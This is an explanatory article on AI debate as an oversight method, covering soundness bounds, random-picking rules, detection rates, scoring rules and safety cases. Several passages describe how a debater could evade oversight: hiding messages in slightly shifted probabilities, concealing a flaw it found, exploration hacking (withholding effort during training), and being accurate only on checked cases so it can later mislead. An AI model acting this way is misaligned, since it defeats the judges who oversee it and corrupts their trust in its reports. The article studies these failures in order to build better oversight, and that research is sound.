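"Comparable" is also generous, because the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of *q*·2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. The bound also includes a factor of 1/η², and the theorem is only useful if η is smaller than the reward for honesty. If that reward is 1/256, the second factor is more than 65,000. The bound is an upper limit, and a real Bob might not need to be nearly that large, but the theorem doesn't show that two similar models would be evenly matched.

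The soundness guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a particular false claim. The guarantee also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader, Alice, commits to a strategy and a follower, Bob, chooses the best response to it. If Alice keeps changing her strategy during training, Bob may always be responding to an old one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

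### Picking a subclaim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found simpler rules for the same class of questions. In their example, Alice has to defend a statistical assumption in her social science project. Suppose everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the 99 relevant papers are correct and support it.

Alice says that 66 of the papers support the assumption. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding one that doesn't support it. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it.

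| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest wrong ones if the claim is false | Chance that one random pick finds a wrong one | Chance over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 1 in 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 1 in 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |

The last column is for a debate in which each paper's claim depends in the same way on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more. The rules require Alice to avoid arguments like those in the bottom rows:

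1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim under a rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat the process for that subclaim.
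4. After *d* rounds, a person answers the last question. Alice wins if her answer was the same.

The measure in step 2 is fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t_i*, which can't be negative. Every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights:

minimise Σ *t_i*, subject to Σ_{*i* in *B*} *t_i* ≥ 1 for every set *B* that would change the conclusion.

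When Alice names 66 papers, any 17 of them must have a total weight of at least 1. Each paper therefore gets a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. When she names 50, the sensitivity is 50. The weights can also differ. If the assumption also required one particular data set to be genuine, that subclaim would need a weight of 1 by itself, and with 66 papers Bob would pick it about one time in five.

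If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her wrong answers would change it, so her wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ. If Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer, and at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance of doing so in all *d* rounds.

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, the complete argument contains 99³ = 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and after 293 runs the chance is at least 99%. Each run requires one human answer, so the judge answers 293 questions instead of nearly a million.

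Fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is the ρ in the definition of stability, so Alice needs the same kind of argument as in prover-estimator debate. But the guarantee here is much stronger, because it holds for every individual question and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also has explicit instructions. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims but not whether any of them is true, so a few lines of code could play his part when the conclusion is a majority vote.

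These figures hold only if the judge's answers are always correct. If people gave a wrong answer one time in 100, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs. The judge couldn't allow her a few losses, because a dishonest Alice might lose only one run in 64. Asking several people each question would be safer.

### How much checking is unavoidable

Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Suppose every step of Alice's argument has sensitivity at least ρ, and Bob and the judge can ask *m* questions about the lowest-level claims. However they choose their questions, another possible set of human answers reverses the final conclusion and differs only on claims they are unlikely to ask about, so they would notice the difference with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

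To be right at least 99% of the time in both cases, they need at least 0.98ρ^*d* questions, or 63 when ρ is 4 and *d* is 3. The result holds even if Bob is honest and both he and the judge can see the entire tree of subclaims.

This limit includes the questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting human judgement. In the example with 99³ (970,299) claims, doubly-efficient debate would need only one answer from the judge, but Alice would have to write out every claim and Bob would have to check them all.

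Li and colleagues assume that the questions at the lowest level are all different and that the only way to learn about human judgement is to query it. If people's answers followed a known pattern, a few of them might reveal many others, and the limit would no longer apply.

### Why the judge is a black box

Complexity theorists can do much better when they know exactly how a computation works. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, without an opponent. The proof turns logic into algebra. For example, "x and y" becomes x × y, which gives the right result when x and y are 0 or 1. The verifier catches lies by evaluating the algebraic version at other, randomly chosen numbers.

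This fails when part of the computation is a person's opinion, because a person can say whether a study is flawed but not what they would think if "the study was randomised" had a truth value of 7.

A theorem relativises if it remains true when everyone can query the same black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE is false for some black boxes, so it does not relativise. The theorem that debate can settle everything in PSPACE does relativise. The debaters argue about the original formula, and the judge needs the black box only for ordinary questions at the end. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, say the second debater is needed to make the theorem relativise.

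Debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which has to be truthful, and some researchers doubt that this is realistic. A method with a single prover would avoid the need for two systems, but an earlier result shows that no such method can work for every computation that uses a black box. If the conclusion depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check them all.

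Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The prover first sends a checksum, a short code that it calculates from its full list of questions and answers, which makes the list hard to change later. The verifier then checks a few entries. In the most efficient version, which is secure against cheating provers with limited computing power, the number of human answers grows in proportion to 1/ε. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could make a computation more robust.

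This is similar to the random picking of Li and colleagues, who point out that a robust computation always has limited fractional block sensitivity. The single-prover method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Alice can split up her claim during the debate. But the objection about equal abilities is weak against the random-picking rules, because Bob needs so little ability to follow them.

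### True claims that still lose

Prover-estimator debate and the random-picking rules both reject true claims that have only fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't distinguish a sound fragile argument from an obfuscated one. They also argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgements. Alice needs to find only one stable argument, even if most arguments for her claim are fragile.

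But some claims are inherently fragile. A mathematical proof, for example, fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

Our two-million-line program is a harder case because it is safe only if every part is safe. If Alice divides it in half ten times, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but the chance of finding a single faulty block is 1 in 1,024. Bob would do equally well by picking one of the 1,024 blocks at random. For claims of this kind, the theory offers no advantage over checking everything.

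Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice submits a large change to some code and Bob estimates where the bugs are likely to be. Alice has to supply enough tests that they are convincing together, even if no single test is. That should work for bugs that would make many tests fail, but it does little to rule out a bug that only one forty-byte input triggers.

Both completeness proofs also assume that Alice can answer every question she might face about her own subclaims, down to the ones that a person settles. An expert who has good reasons for a conclusion may be unable to do this, so neither proof guarantees that such an expert will win. The honest side of the iceberg debate ran into this problem when it chose a subclaim without checking what evidence was available.

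### Choosing among correct arguments

When Alice wins with a true claim, she may have had many correct arguments to choose from. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that she can use this freedom for her own purposes. In the caffeine review, for instance, she could describe the sound studies in an order that makes one university look especially good. Everything she said would be true and the verdict would be correct, but she would still have influenced the judge on a matter that nobody was checking.

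One analysis of the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate covers how Alice could send messages through the probabilities she reports. These have to be accurate only to within a certain tolerance, so she can shift them slightly up to send one message and slightly down to send another. Small shifts don't affect the outcome of the debate. The information in the record grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until the record contains the whole message. If Alice halves the shift to be safer, she needs about four times as many rounds.

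Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also look for errors that persist over several rounds, even if each is too small to object to. This limits how far Alice can keep shifting her probabilities in one direction, but gives the judge some extra work. Alice can still choose which true things to say and in what order.

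## How can a debater show that it searched well enough?

After an hour with the two-million-line program, a debater will often have to say "I don't know whether it is safe" or "I looked for a flaw and found none". Either statement can be an honest report of a careful search, but a debater that was lazy, or that found a flaw and kept quiet, could say the same. An honest debater therefore needs some way to back up these statements.

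### Arguing for ignorance

Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, a debater could answer every question with "I don't know". In the holiday example, Alice could say that nobody can confidently rank Alaska and Bali because the two are too different. Bob then has to name an advantage of Bali. He defeats her argument if she can't respond with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds impossible to compare with it.

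A small game illustrates the rule. Max moves first and wants the final number to be high, and Min wants it to be low. If Max goes left, Min chooses between 7 and 2. If Max goes right, Min can either end the game at 4 or let Max choose between 5 and 1. With best play, the left side is worth 2. The right side is worth 4, because Min would rather stop at 4 than let Max take 5. Max therefore goes right, and the game is worth 4.

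Suppose the players debate whether the game is worth at most 4, and can play only two moves. Min can prove that it is by choosing the outcome worth 2 if Max moves left and the outcome worth 4 if Max moves right. Max can't claim that the question is too deep, because Min's reply settles it within two moves in either case.

If we replace the 4 with a 10, Min lets Max choose, so the game is worth 5. Max can't prove this in two moves, because the 5 comes only on the third. But Max can prove that two moves aren't enough to show that the value is at most 4. Max goes right. Min can then stop at 10, which is more than 4, or pass the choice back to Max, which ends the debate with both 5 and 1 still possible. The right answer for a debate of this length is therefore "I don't know", and Max wins by giving it.

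The same idea works for longer games. If a debate can last only 100 moves, Alice can claim that a position will take longer than that to resolve, and then play to delay the result while Bob tries to win quickly. Pointing out that very long games exist isn't enough. Professional Go games rarely last more than 400 moves, although people have constructed artificial ones with over 10^47 moves.

This proof is weaker when the players are bounded, because Alice may last 100 moves only because Bob overlooked a quick win. Likewise, an opponent can refute a debater that claims ignorance about the program by finding the forty-byte input within the hour, but an opponent who finds nothing may be bad at finding bugs.

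Irving and colleagues also admit that the rule is hard to balance. Debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can be certain of anything. The designers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice when one gave a confident answer but should have admitted ignorance, if its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

### What a failed search proves

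Let *p* be the chance of a flaw before the search, and let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that the search would find a flaw if there were one. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(flaw | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

When *p* is 50% and *d* is 90%, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The result depends heavily on *d*:

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a failed search |
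|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 2% | 49.5% |

Two debaters can agree that a search found nothing and still disagree about what that implies. To settle the disagreement, the judge needs to know the detection rate, which is the probability that the search would have found something if it were there.

Search teams at sea use the same formula, and they can lose a lot of time if they overestimate the detection rate. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the hunt for an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Searchers on two ships spent a month listening for the beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. The analysts gave the sensors a 90% chance of picking up a working beacon within 1,730 metres. After allowing for beacons that the crash might have destroyed, they put the detection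 rate at 77%. They therefore cut the weight of every place within range of the ships' tracks to 23% of its previous value, before rescaling.

The wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators recovered one of the beacons, it gave no signal even with a full battery. The real detection rate had probably been zero. The analysts had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that ignored the month of listening, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. Stone and colleagues note that operators' estimates of their own equipment tend to be optimistic. A judge should probably expect a debater's estimate of its own search to be optimistic too.

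Repeating a search for bugs doesn't help if the method can't detect them. Suppose each search has a 90% chance of finding a bug that the debater's method can detect, but the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the method can't detect this kind of bug. One search that finds nothing lowers the judge's estimate of the chance of a bug from 50% to 27%. However many times the debater repeats the search, that estimate never falls below 23%.

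### Planted errors

The judge could measure the detection rate by planting errors and counting how many the debater finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

If the best system reports no error in a similar paper that had a 50% chance of containing one, the formula lowers that chance to about 22%. But this figure is an average, and some kinds of error are much harder to detect than others. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A report of no errors might therefore give the judge no evidence about whether a paper contains omissions like these.

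The rate also depends on who plants the errors. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and it took several attempts to make them hard enough. Other tests produced much lower rates. In *FLAWS* (2025), the best model identified 39% of the errors inserted to undermine papers' main claims, even with ten guesses per paper. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system found 27% of the errors in 115 papers. Newer models would probably do better on all three tests, but a judge would still have to decide which set of errors most resembles the real ones. Litvak says nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

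Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) compared planted and real software bugs in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*. They tested eight fuzzers, tools that look for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, using more than 80 years of processor time in total. In the three test programs that had both planted bugs and known real ones, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs (76%) and none of the 50 real ones.

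A judge who relied on the detection rate for planted bugs would conclude that a failed search lowers the chance of a bug from 50% to 19%. But a tool that found even 6% of real bugs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50, if detections were independent. At a detection rate of 6%, a failed search lowers the chance of a bug only to about 48%.

Bundt and colleagues trace much of the difference to how people plant bugs. The most common method runs the program on an ordinary input and adds bugs along the path the program takes. This guarantees that some input can trigger each bug, but it puts the bugs in code that the fuzzers reach easily. Planting bugs in rarely used code would be more realistic, but the planter may not know whether any input can trigger them. More recent methods make planted bugs harder to find, but they are still much easier to find than real ones.

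Planted flaws can also be too hard to find. A judge could plant a bug that only someone who had factored a 617-digit number could trigger, and every debater would score zero. A judge who has never found a real bug has little basis for choosing the right difficulty.

### Audits and second searchers

Instead of planting errors, the judge could choose 20 of the program's 1,000 blocks of code at random, have another system examine each one for a month, and check whether the debater missed anything. Such a random audit works reasonably well when flaws are common, but, like random checks of the 1,024 claims, it will almost always miss a single flaw.

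The audit can miss flaws too, so it can overstate the debater's detection rate. Suppose the audited code contains 100 flaws, and 50 of them are of a kind that neither the debater nor the auditor can see. If the auditor finds the other 50 and the debater had found 45 of those, the debater appears to have a detection rate of 90%, but its real rate is 45%.

Audits are better at catching flaws that a debater noticed but left out of its report. The tests in *ProReviewer* found cases where the system had noted an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. A judge with access to the log can catch the omission without knowing how to find the error.

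The judge could also compare the flaws found by two searchers of similar ability. If the opponent finds 50 flaws and the debater independently found 40 of them, the debater's detection rate is probably about 80%. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by catching and marking some animals and seeing how many of them appear in a second catch.

This estimate fails if the searchers miss the same errors. Litvak ran each general-purpose model on the papers several times, and the extra runs found no additional errors. A judge who treated two runs of the same model as independent searchers would therefore have estimated a detection rate of 100%, when the real rate was at most 71%. This is a serious problem in debate because the two debaters are often copies of one model. Different models overlap less, and the general-purpose ones together found 91 of the errors in Litvak's study, but they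 can still share a weakness, such as failing to notice omissions.

An opponent may also stay silent for strategic reasons. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume, if a debate ended with no outstanding objections, that nobody had left out an obvious objection the judge would probably have accepted, but they were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding, while one that is already winning may prefer to concede a point. The meaning of silence therefore depends on the debaters' rewards as well as on how well the opponent searched.

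### Paying for calibrated doubt

A debater that expects to be rewarded for accurate probabilities has a reason to disclose its own detection rate. Rewarding only wins discourages this, because a rival that says 99.99% usually beats a debater that honestly says 98%, as in the earlier example.

Proper scoring rules remove this incentive. Formally, let *S*(*D*, ω) be the payment for stating the probabilities *D* when the outcome is ω. If *D* is what the forecaster really believes, a strictly proper rule ensures that, for every other set of probabilities *D′*,

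Σ *D*(ω)*S*(*D*, ω) > Σ *D*(ω)*S*(*D′*, ω).

Two well-known examples are the logarithmic rule and the Brier rule, which penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the result. Under the Brier rule, stating the honest 98% gives an average penalty of 0.0196, and stating 99.99% gives 0.0200. Exaggerating therefore increases the penalty by only about 2%, compared with about 88% under the logarithmic rule. Both rules favour honesty, but the difference under the Brier rule might be too small to affect training much.

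Barnes and Christiano used a logarithmic measure of how much the evidence favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. They specified that training should maximise a debater's expected score rather than its chance of winning. If the judge used the measure only to pick a winner, the overconfident rival would still usually win.

### Paying for the search

Scoring rules can reward effort as well as honesty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the program has a bug, and the judge deducts $100 times the Brier penalty from the debater's pay. Without searching, the debater should say 50% and lose $25. If it runs a search that detects 90% of bugs, it loses $4.55 on average, because it either finds the bug or can honestly lower its estimate to 9%. The search therefore saves it about $20 on average. A search that detects 2% of bugs would save only 25 cents.

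A debater loses more by pretending to have searched well. If it runs the 2% search, finds nothing and says 9% anyway, it loses about $41 on average, compared with $25 for an honest answer.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states that, among forecasters who start from the same beliefs, those with more information have a higher expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule. But searching uses resources, and the gain in score may not justify them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies an expert who can flip a coin to learn its bias but has to pay for each flip. Every proper rule gets the expert to report its belief honestly, but the number of flips it makes depends on the rule.

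For example, suppose we scale the Brier and logarithmic rules so that settling a 50–50 question is worth $100 to the debater under either. Settling whether a program has a bug when the chance is 1% is then worth about $4 under the Brier rule and $8 under the logarithmic rule. If the search costs $6, the debater will do it only under the logarithmic rule. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that each of these rules provides the strongest incentive to gather information in some circumstances.

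Someone still has to find out what is true, which is particularly hard when the claim is that no flaw exists. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of containing a bug, but people eventually discover only a fifth of such bugs. If the judge treats every undiscovered bug as absent, the debater gets the best expected score by reporting a 2% chance of a bug. The rule then rewards the debater for predicting whether people will find a bug rather than whether one exists.

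### Rational proofs

For some questions, the judge can work out the payment without knowing the answer. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) describes a prover who wants to maximise its payment and a judge who can do only a little computation. The method works for counting problems in which the judge can easily check any single case.

Suppose a prover is asked how many primes there are up to 20. The prover gives a total, and the judge picks one of the 20 numbers at random and tests whether it is prime. The judge then pays the prover as if its answer were a forecast of that test. An answer of eight counts as a forecast of 8/20, or 40%, which is the true probability. Under Azar and Micali's payment rule, the right answer earns $1.52 on average, and an answer of nine earns $1.515.

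The judge never verifies the total, but the prover tells the truth because the true answer earns it a higher average reward than any other. The same method would let a judge get the number of primes below 2^200 from a single message and one primality test, whereas the debate needed an opponent and 200 rounds of halving.

The incentive to be exact can be tiny. With numbers up to 2^200, being off by one costs the prover about 10^-120 dollars on average. This is partly an advantage for a bounded prover, since a close estimate earns almost the full payment, while in the debate about primes any inexact total was false. But the prover has no reason to do the enormous extra work needed for the exact total. If the question is how many forty-byte inputs trigger a bug, the judge needs to know whether the answer is "none" or "one", but that difference is worth even less to the prover.

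In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015), the judge cross-checks several provers' answers and pays the provers accordingly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the judge can settle more problems this way than with a single prover, even if a wrong answer must reduce the provers' payment by at least a fixed amount.

Azar and Micali assume that the prover has unlimited computing power, so it always knows the answer and the payment only has to make it honest. They leave open whether a judge could tell such a prover from an ignorant one with limited computing power. They also mention Alvaro Sandroni's discouraging result that, when experts predict uncertain events, an ignorant expert has some chance of passing any test that a knowledgeable one passes.

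### Whether the debater really tried

Payments and measured detection rates help only if training produces debaters that use the abilities they have. Irving and colleagues worried that this could fail without any bad intent. Two debaters might learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Regular practice on planted lies, or against opponents saved from earlier stages of training, might prevent this. The judge would also have to keep measuring the detection rate, because an earlier good result might no longer hold.

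A debater might also hold back deliberately. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) addresses this possibility. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and learns honesty through debate.

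The first of the four main claims in Buhl and colleagues' argument is that training has taught the debaters to play close to their best. The developers can observe that scores have stopped improving, but scores would also level off if a debater avoided certain good arguments so that training never reinforced them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Their argument therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the debaters aren't giving up substantial rewards by leaving strategies untried.

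If the guarantee fails, much of the rest of the argument fails too. The second claim, that a well-played debate rewards correct answers, doesn't cover a debate in which one side knows about the flaw and doesn't mention it. The judge would see the same thing as if that side had searched honestly and found nothing.

Buhl and colleagues think this is easier than proving that a model has no hidden aims, because developers only have to show that the model isn't passing up much reward, without having to define or detect scheming. That helps only if the reward is sound, since exploring more with a bad reward can make the results worse. They say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap in their argument.

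One of their suggestions is to take many samples from a model that the developers already trust and see how much better its best attempts are than its usual ones. This gives a minimum for what the debater should be able to achieve with more training. A debater much more capable than the trusted model could meet that minimum while still holding back much of its ability.

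## How can a debater defend a judgement based on experience?

An expert debater might skim the program without searching most of its two million lines, stop at a routine that copies text into a fixed block of memory, and say that it looks wrong. Its only reason is that it has seen many routines, and the faulty ones tend to look like this. The judgement may be excellent, but it comes with no chain of steps for an opponent to attack or a judge to check.

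Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or computation, and the other is to learn patterns from data and apply them to new cases. Debate suits step-by-step reasoning, but Barnes told Filan that it works badly, or at least very inefficiently, for judgements based on learned patterns. Suppose a model defends a claim by saying that a rule of thumb worked on all its training data. To check this, the judge would have to go through the training data, which nobody can do every time such a claim comes up.

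That may be too pessimistic about a single, clearly stated rule, because a random check of past cases would soon show whether it often fails. But an expert's sense of what looks wrong is rarely one rule, and the cases that matter may be rare. If only 40 of two million past routines resembled the suspicious one, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none.

### "I have been right before"

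The simplest defence is a track record. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a debater's hunches are right 99% of the time or 80% of the time. After 50 correct hunches in a row, the odds are more than 40,000 to one that the rate is 99%.

Christiano accepts this kind of argument up to a point. He thinks a reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. For example, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan stated many theorems without proving them. If other people then prove many of these theorems, they have good reason to believe the next one. The difficulty starts when the same intuition also leads to claims that nobody can verify.

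A debater's hunches might be right in general, or they might be right only when somebody can check them. Both hypotheses predict a perfect record on the checked cases, so no number of successes on those cases changes the odds between them. Usually the second hypothesis seems contrived, and a judge can reasonably give it a low probability from the start. Christiano objects that it is no longer contrived if the debater has aims of its own. A debater that wants people to believe one particular falsehood later has good reason to be right until then.

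A reader objected that the probability of the second hypothesis could stay close to 50%, far too high for a method that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano asked where the 50% came from and said that a source that is merely unreliable outside the checked cases probably isn't catastrophic. The danger comes from a source that uses the unchecked cases to steer events. Still, even a small chance of a harmful exception adds up over many judgements, just as small doubts about each step add up over a long argument.

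The judge could respond by hiding which answers somebody will check, so that the debater can't answer test questions honestly and lie only on the others. But some questions are hard to disguise as tests, because the debater will recognise that nobody could have settled them yet.

Christiano answers that the judge has to know everything the debater knows that bears on the question, a relation called epistemic dominance. This may be easy for simple methods. Fitting a straight line to data takes much less work than choosing a good line by hand, but the fitted line probably contains nothing hidden from the person who uses it. A large neural network might contain a great deal that is hidden from its user.

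### Hypotheses that people can read

Barnes and Christiano suggested another method for knowledge that debate handles badly. They call it imitative generalisation, or "learning the prior", and Barnes also discussed it with Filan as an addition to debate. The machine looks for patterns in the data, but people decide which patterns are plausible and what follows from them:

1. The machine proposes a set of hypotheses, *z*, in a form that people can read.
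2. People judge how plausible *z* is before seeing the data. Call this P(*z*).
3. For each past case *x_i*, people judge how probable the recorded outcome *y_i* would be if *z* were true. A model can learn to predict these judgements, so people don't have to make all of them.
4. The machine searches for the *z* that maximises log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y_i* | *x_i*, *z*).
5. People use the winning *z* to judge new cases, and a model learns to imitate them.

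Suppose the data cover 1,000 programs, of which 100 had memory bugs. One hypothesis is that every program has a 10% chance of a bug. Another is that the chance is 30% for programs with home-made memory routines and 5% for the rest. If a fifth of the programs have home-made routines, and bugs occur at exactly these rates, the second hypothesis makes the records about 10^19 times more probable than the first. The second hypothesis is then more probable overall, unless people found it absurdly implausible to begin with.

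The hypothesis about home-made routines is a better explanation than a list of the 100 faulty programs, even though the list would fit the records perfectly. There are about 10^140 possible lists of that length, and people have no reason to favour any of them in advance. The list also doesn't help predict whether program 1,001 will be faulty.

In ordinary training, a network may learn any pattern that fits the data, including "be right whenever somebody checks". A track record can't rule out that pattern either. In imitative generalisation, the pattern would have to appear in *z*, where people could read it and reject it.

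The main obstacle is that an expert's feel for code may depend on millions of small patterns, and *z* might have to be longer than an encyclopedia to capture them. People couldn't read it, let alone judge how plausible it was as a whole. They could split the job into subquestions for a model to answer, or have two debaters argue about parts of *z*, but a false or manipulative passage could still go unnoticed, much like a false step in an obfuscated argument. If the designers keep *z* short enough to read, the method loses whatever expert knowledge doesn't fit.

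### Estimates without proof

A debater might instead look for a reason why its hunch should be right, even if it can't prove it. Suppose 15 billiard balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. A physicist would probably guess that after 20 seconds the chance that most of them are on the left is about 50%. An exact calculation would have to track a distribution over 60 numbers, because each ball needs two for its position and two for its velocity.

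Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe a shortcut. If we treat the balls as independent of one another, we need to follow the distribution for only one ball, which involves four numbers. It spreads almost evenly over the table within 20 seconds, which gives the physicist's 50%. They call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument, meaning one that supports an estimate without proving it and that further arguments may overturn. Its main ingredient is the presumption of independence: unless someone gives a reason to think that *A* and *B* are related, estimate

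P(*A* and *B*) ≈ P(*A*) × P(*B*).

The presumption can fail badly. A random number *x* up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, so under the presumption we would expect *x* and *x* + 1 to both be prime with probability about 1/(ln *N*)². But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu, then all at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that handles such revisions. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments and return a best estimate, even when the arguments fall short of the complete proof that a proof checker needs.

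They work through the question of whether *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ = *c*⁴ has any solution in positive whole numbers. Take some *a*, and let *b* be no larger than *a*. The sum then lies between *a*⁴ and 2*a*⁴. That range contains *a* numbers of the form *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ and about 0.19*a* fourth powers. If the two kinds of number are unrelated, we should expect about *a* × 0.19*a* / *a*⁴ = 0.19/*a*² coincidences. Adding up over all values of *a*, with some care over the small ones, gives a 2.8% chance of a solution. Further arguments then change the estimate:

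| Argument | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Presumption of independence alone | 2.8% |
| A direct check finds no solution with *a* = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another, so only solutions without a common factor count separately | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

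There is no solution, so the last two arguments moved the estimate the wrong way, although both are valid. Checking a modest number of further cases lowers the estimated chance of a solution to about 0.01%.

For cubes, the same method first gives a probability of 100% that a solution exists, but none does. The presumption fails because any solution would generate infinitely many others, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Once someone points this out and checks the small cases, the estimate falls from 100% to zero. Christiano and colleagues regard a reversal this large as unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴ has no solutions. The heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, though very thinly spread, and a mathematician found one in 1988.

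### What an estimator should satisfy

To make the idea precise, Christiano and colleagues list properties that a good estimator should have, whatever arguments it has received:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- If a debater can prove that a quantity isn't negative, it can supply the proof as an argument, and the estimate is then never negative.
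- Irrelevant arguments make no difference, and neither does repeating or reordering arguments.
- If no argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu don't know of any estimator with all of these properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, follows a calculation step by step and tracks averages, variances and how groups of quantities vary together. It treats any relationship it doesn't track as zero, which can give impossible results.

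For example, suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.9, as do *Y* and *Z*, but nobody has calculated the correlation between *X* and *Z*. If the method fills the gap with zero, it estimates the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² as −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A guess of 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9, would give a sensible 0.42. In some harder cases, nobody knows what to fill in.

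An estimator with these properties would let a judge turn a debater's reasons into a number without relying on the debater's confidence. It would also give weight to a good argument immediately, whereas a logical inductor would do so only after such arguments had predicted well. But the debater still has to find the reasons, and an expert may recognise that a routine is faulty without knowing how they could tell.

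### Arguments that all push one way

Debaters choose their arguments to win. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter with a simple example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, it reaches the true value of 78.

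Suppose a debater wants the estimate to be high. Nine of the digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If the debater proves only those nine, the estimate rises to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. An opponent who proves only the other eleven digits can lower it to 58.5. Every proof is correct in both cases, so the judge would find nothing wrong by checking them.

Letting both sides speak doesn't help much. If each debater can prove three digits, one will choose 9, 9 and 8, and the other will choose three zeros. The judge's estimate ends at 89, hardly better than the 90 from before the debate.

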